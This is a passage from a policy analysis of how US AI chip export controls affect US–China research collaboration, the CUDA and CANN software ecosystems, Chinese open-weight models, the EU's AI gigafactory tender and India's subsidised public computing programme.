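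So far, the affiliates rule, which is not specific to chips, has posed a greater risk to joint projects than the chip controls have. In a letter to BIS, the Association of American Universities and two other university groups objected that their members would have to trace who owned each foreign partner. If a university knew that a blacklisted company held a stake in a partner but could not determine the size of the stake, it would have to apply for a licence or drop the partner. The groups expected many universities to drop the partner, and they thought BIS had underestimated the number of applications because universities would apply as a precaution. The groups wanted a lighter rule, and BIS suspended this one after six weeks, so there was little time to test their predictions. The predictions are, however, consistent with the older complaint about over-compliance.

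### Joint papers, citations and careers

American and Chinese researchers began writing fewer papers together before the chip controls existed. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* (2022), a Stanford report counted about 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 in 2020. Across a wider range of critical technologies, collaboration peaked in 2019, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025).

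Leading AI researchers in the US and China, at least, have continued to collaborate since then. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that about 3% of papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had authors from institutions in both countries in 2025, much the same as the year before. NeurIPS is selective, however, and well-known laboratories can probably keep foreign partners more easily than small departments can.

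There is some evidence that losing these partnerships would harm AI research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* uses data on more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers. It matches joint papers with similar ones from a single country and finds that the joint papers had more impact. Matching can't fully rule out that the best scientists find it easier to attract foreign partners, so ending a collaboration might reduce impact by less than the comparison suggests.

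Scientists' movement and citations also changed early. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to follow scientists as US–China tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Scientists in China cited American work less, with no matching decline in American citations of Chinese work. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2–6%.

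Most established Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 top AI researchers from 2019. Of the 100 Chinese researchers in it who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. This is consistent with Flynn and colleagues, because a researcher with a job and a family in California is much less likely to move than a 22-year-old choosing where to study. Counting only the top researchers who return would therefore miss most of the change.

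None of these studies isolates the effect of chip controls, and several other causes came first.

| Possible cause | When it began | What it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| China Initiative (US prosecutions, often of academics who had not disclosed Chinese ties) | November 2018, ended February 2022 | joint projects and funding |
| Pandemic | early 2020; China reopened its border in January 2023 | visits, conferences and enrolment |
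| US visa ban on graduate students linked to China's military-civil fusion | June 2020 | study and recruitment |
| China's Data Security Law | September 2021 | sharing of data from China |
| First AI chip controls | October 2022 | purchases and work on chip-making |

No published study appears to have convincingly compared joint papers in the controlled fields with those in other fields. Even that comparison would have a serious weakness. Visa officers and university security offices also pay most attention to chips and AI, so their scrutiny could explain a fall in joint papers limited to those fields. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that chip controls added to a separation already under way, by an amount nobody has measured.

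### Nvidia's software and Huawei's alternative

The clearest technical division is in the software that makes AI chips work. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free tool that runs on many kinds of hardware. PyTorch relies on libraries of small programs, called kernels, that carry out each mathematical operation on a particular chip. Nvidia provides these libraries through its CUDA software platform, and Huawei through CANN.

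Moving an ordinary model from Nvidia to Huawei chips can take little more than an adapter and a few changed lines of code. It is harder when researchers have written their own kernels to make a new method fast, which is common at the frontier. Someone has to rewrite those kernels for the other chip and check that the results still agree, since small differences in rounding can build up over a long training run. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips shows that Huawei's engineers can't always fix such problems quickly.

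Researchers' habits keep the division in place. Philippe Notton, who runs the European processor company SiPearl, told Science|Business that researchers will use Nvidia as long as they work with CUDA. He wanted European research funding to favour applications written with other software. Both CANN and researchers' reliance on CUDA date from well before the controls. But the controls and Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases force Chinese laboratories that can't buy enough Nvidia chips to learn CANN.

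Some Chinese developers now design models with domestic chips in mind. In August 2025 DeepSeek said that a number format in its V3.1 model suited Chinese chips that were about to be released. The format was not invented in China, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support it. Huawei supported an experimental DeepSeek model on the day it was released that September, and the model also ran on Nvidia's hardware. So far developers have mostly added support for Chinese chips without dropping Nvidia's. The split would be much deeper if leading Chinese models stopped running well on American hardware, because researchers elsewhere could no longer use them or check the results.

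### Open-weight models as continuing exchange

Open-weight models still let researchers build on work from other countries. A laboratory in Ohio can download a Chinese model, study how it works and publish an improved version, and no chip rule prevents this. Alibaba's Qwen alone appeared in 63 of the NeurIPS papers with American authors that WIRED examined.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for the names of open models. They found that researchers in the United States and China mention Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also use these models, but they are almost absent from American patents, where Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. Jin and colleagues suggest that company lawyers prefer not to mention Chinese technology.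 Publication delay may explain part of the gap, because the patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing and DeepSeek became widely known only in January 2025.

Exchange also continues after a model's release, as other developers adapt it. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 versions that others made from them. The best adapted versions often equalled or beat the originals, especially among small models. With so many attempts, some would score well on a public test by luck or by training for it, so the true improvement is probably smaller than the measured one.

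It is much harder to say whether the controls caused China's turn towards open models. The same researchers counted how often programmers copied software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events. For projects related to language models, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associated with China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group.

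The test has several weaknesses. One of the four events was the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American factories and was not an export control. Another was the rule of 2 December 2024. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks later, which would have drawn Chinese programmers to such projects anyway. Most seriously, the researchers guessed each programmer's country from the time of day, assigning every hour up to 17 to China. GitHub's public records use universal time. If the study did too, its "Chinese" group includes Europe's whole working day and the American morning.

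Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese research on saving computing power grew relative to American research after October 2022. They plot the difference in the number of contributions, so general growth in Chinese AI research could explain much of the trend. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to work on efficiency, so the controls probably had some effect. But Chinese companies also publish models to win customers abroad, and the Chinese government was promoting open-source software before the first chip controls.

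This exchange depends on companies continuing to publish. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max restricted foreign researchers' access to that model more than any American rule did. Researchers also learn less from downloading a model than from working together, because the weights reveal little about the training data or the experiments that failed.

### Europe's gigafactories

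To reduce its dependence on foreign computing, the EU plans up to seven "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train advanced models. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips. Agence Europe reported that Europe's most powerful public AI centre has 25,000.

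The advertised investment is €30 billion, but most of it is not yet certain.

| Source of money | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | committed |
| EU, expansion | €4 billion | depends on the next EU budget |
| Member states | €5 billion | must at least match the EU's share |
| Private investors | €20 billion | expected |

Governments promise to spend the public money on computing time once a site is running, not directly on construction. This promise makes it easier for the owners to borrow. Bids for the three large sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the other four to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished approving their contributions. The first sites are supposed to start work within 18 months of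 signing their contracts, so probably in the second half of 2028.

American chip controls are at most a secondary cause of the EU's AI gigafactory plan. The EU had already chosen its first, smaller "AI factories" in December 2024, a month before the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule may have helped win support for the gigafactories, which the Commission announced in February 2025, but the official case for them is the EU's broader dependence on foreign technology. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products and services, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), which does not mention chip controls.

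The list of participants is also weak evidence that fear of American quotas was not the main motive. Eighteen member states had signed up to buy computing time together when the call opened. They were eight of the ten that the Diffusion Rule had favoured and ten of the seventeen that it had put in the middle tier. The middle-tier countries would probably have been keener to join if quotas were the main concern, but some of them are small and may not have the money.

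Although US export controls are supposed to have prompted the gigafactories, their chips will still come from America, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, as a follow-up to the EU–US trade deal. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, 600,000 chips would cost $24 billion, or 60% of what the EU said in that deal it intended to spend on American chips. The gigafactories, Europe's largest project for technological independence, could therefore be the main way the EU makes those purchases.

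The customers may be American too. Bidders can sign up large foreign cloud companies to fill the sites in their early years, and the services those companies sell may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Without these companies, the sites might be underused. The European Commission hopes steady demand will eventually lead to European AI processors. Notton, whose company would benefit, said a European rival to Nvidia's chips would need far more investment. He called the Diffusion Rule "very good news" because it might persuade governments to invest.

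### India's public computing programme

India started earlier and on a smaller scale. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion), with a little under half of the money for computing. The government pays private data-centre companies part of the cost of renting chips to researchers, start-ups and public bodies, and users pay less than a dollar an hour per chip on average. The government had planned for 10,000 chips and had about 38,000 by the end of 2025. In February 2026 it said it would add another 20,000.

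Chip controls can't explain why India's programme began, because ordinary sales to India did not need a licence at the time and the Diffusion Rule came ten months later. India's 38,000 chips would have fitted under the rule's national cap even if each had been as powerful as an H200, but private companies would have had to share the rest of the cap. The rule may have given the government another reason to build quickly, though demand from Indian developers and the wish for models that work in Indian languages would have been reason enough.

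India depends on American suppliers as heavily as Europe does. About three-quarters of the first 18,700 chips that companies offered to the programme were Nvidia H100s and H200s, and nearly all the rest were also American designs.

### What owning the chips protects against

Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can afford to train frontier models, but many more can control where and how models run. The cost of training at the frontier has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access to American models, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their computing power with neighbours.

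Public computing like Europe's or India's gives useful protection against withdrawals like the one in June 2026. A hospital or university running an open-weight model on chips in its own country would have kept it when Anthropic switched its models off. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on them carries more political risk than governments commonly assume.

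National computing gives much less protection against a new chip control. Washington can't easily take back processors already installed in Lisbon or Bangalore, and they would keep working if sales stopped. But they would fall steadily further behind newer chips, and Hoos estimates that their owners would need replacements within about three years. That is enough time to negotiate with Washington or find another supplier, but almost certainly not enough to build a chip industry.
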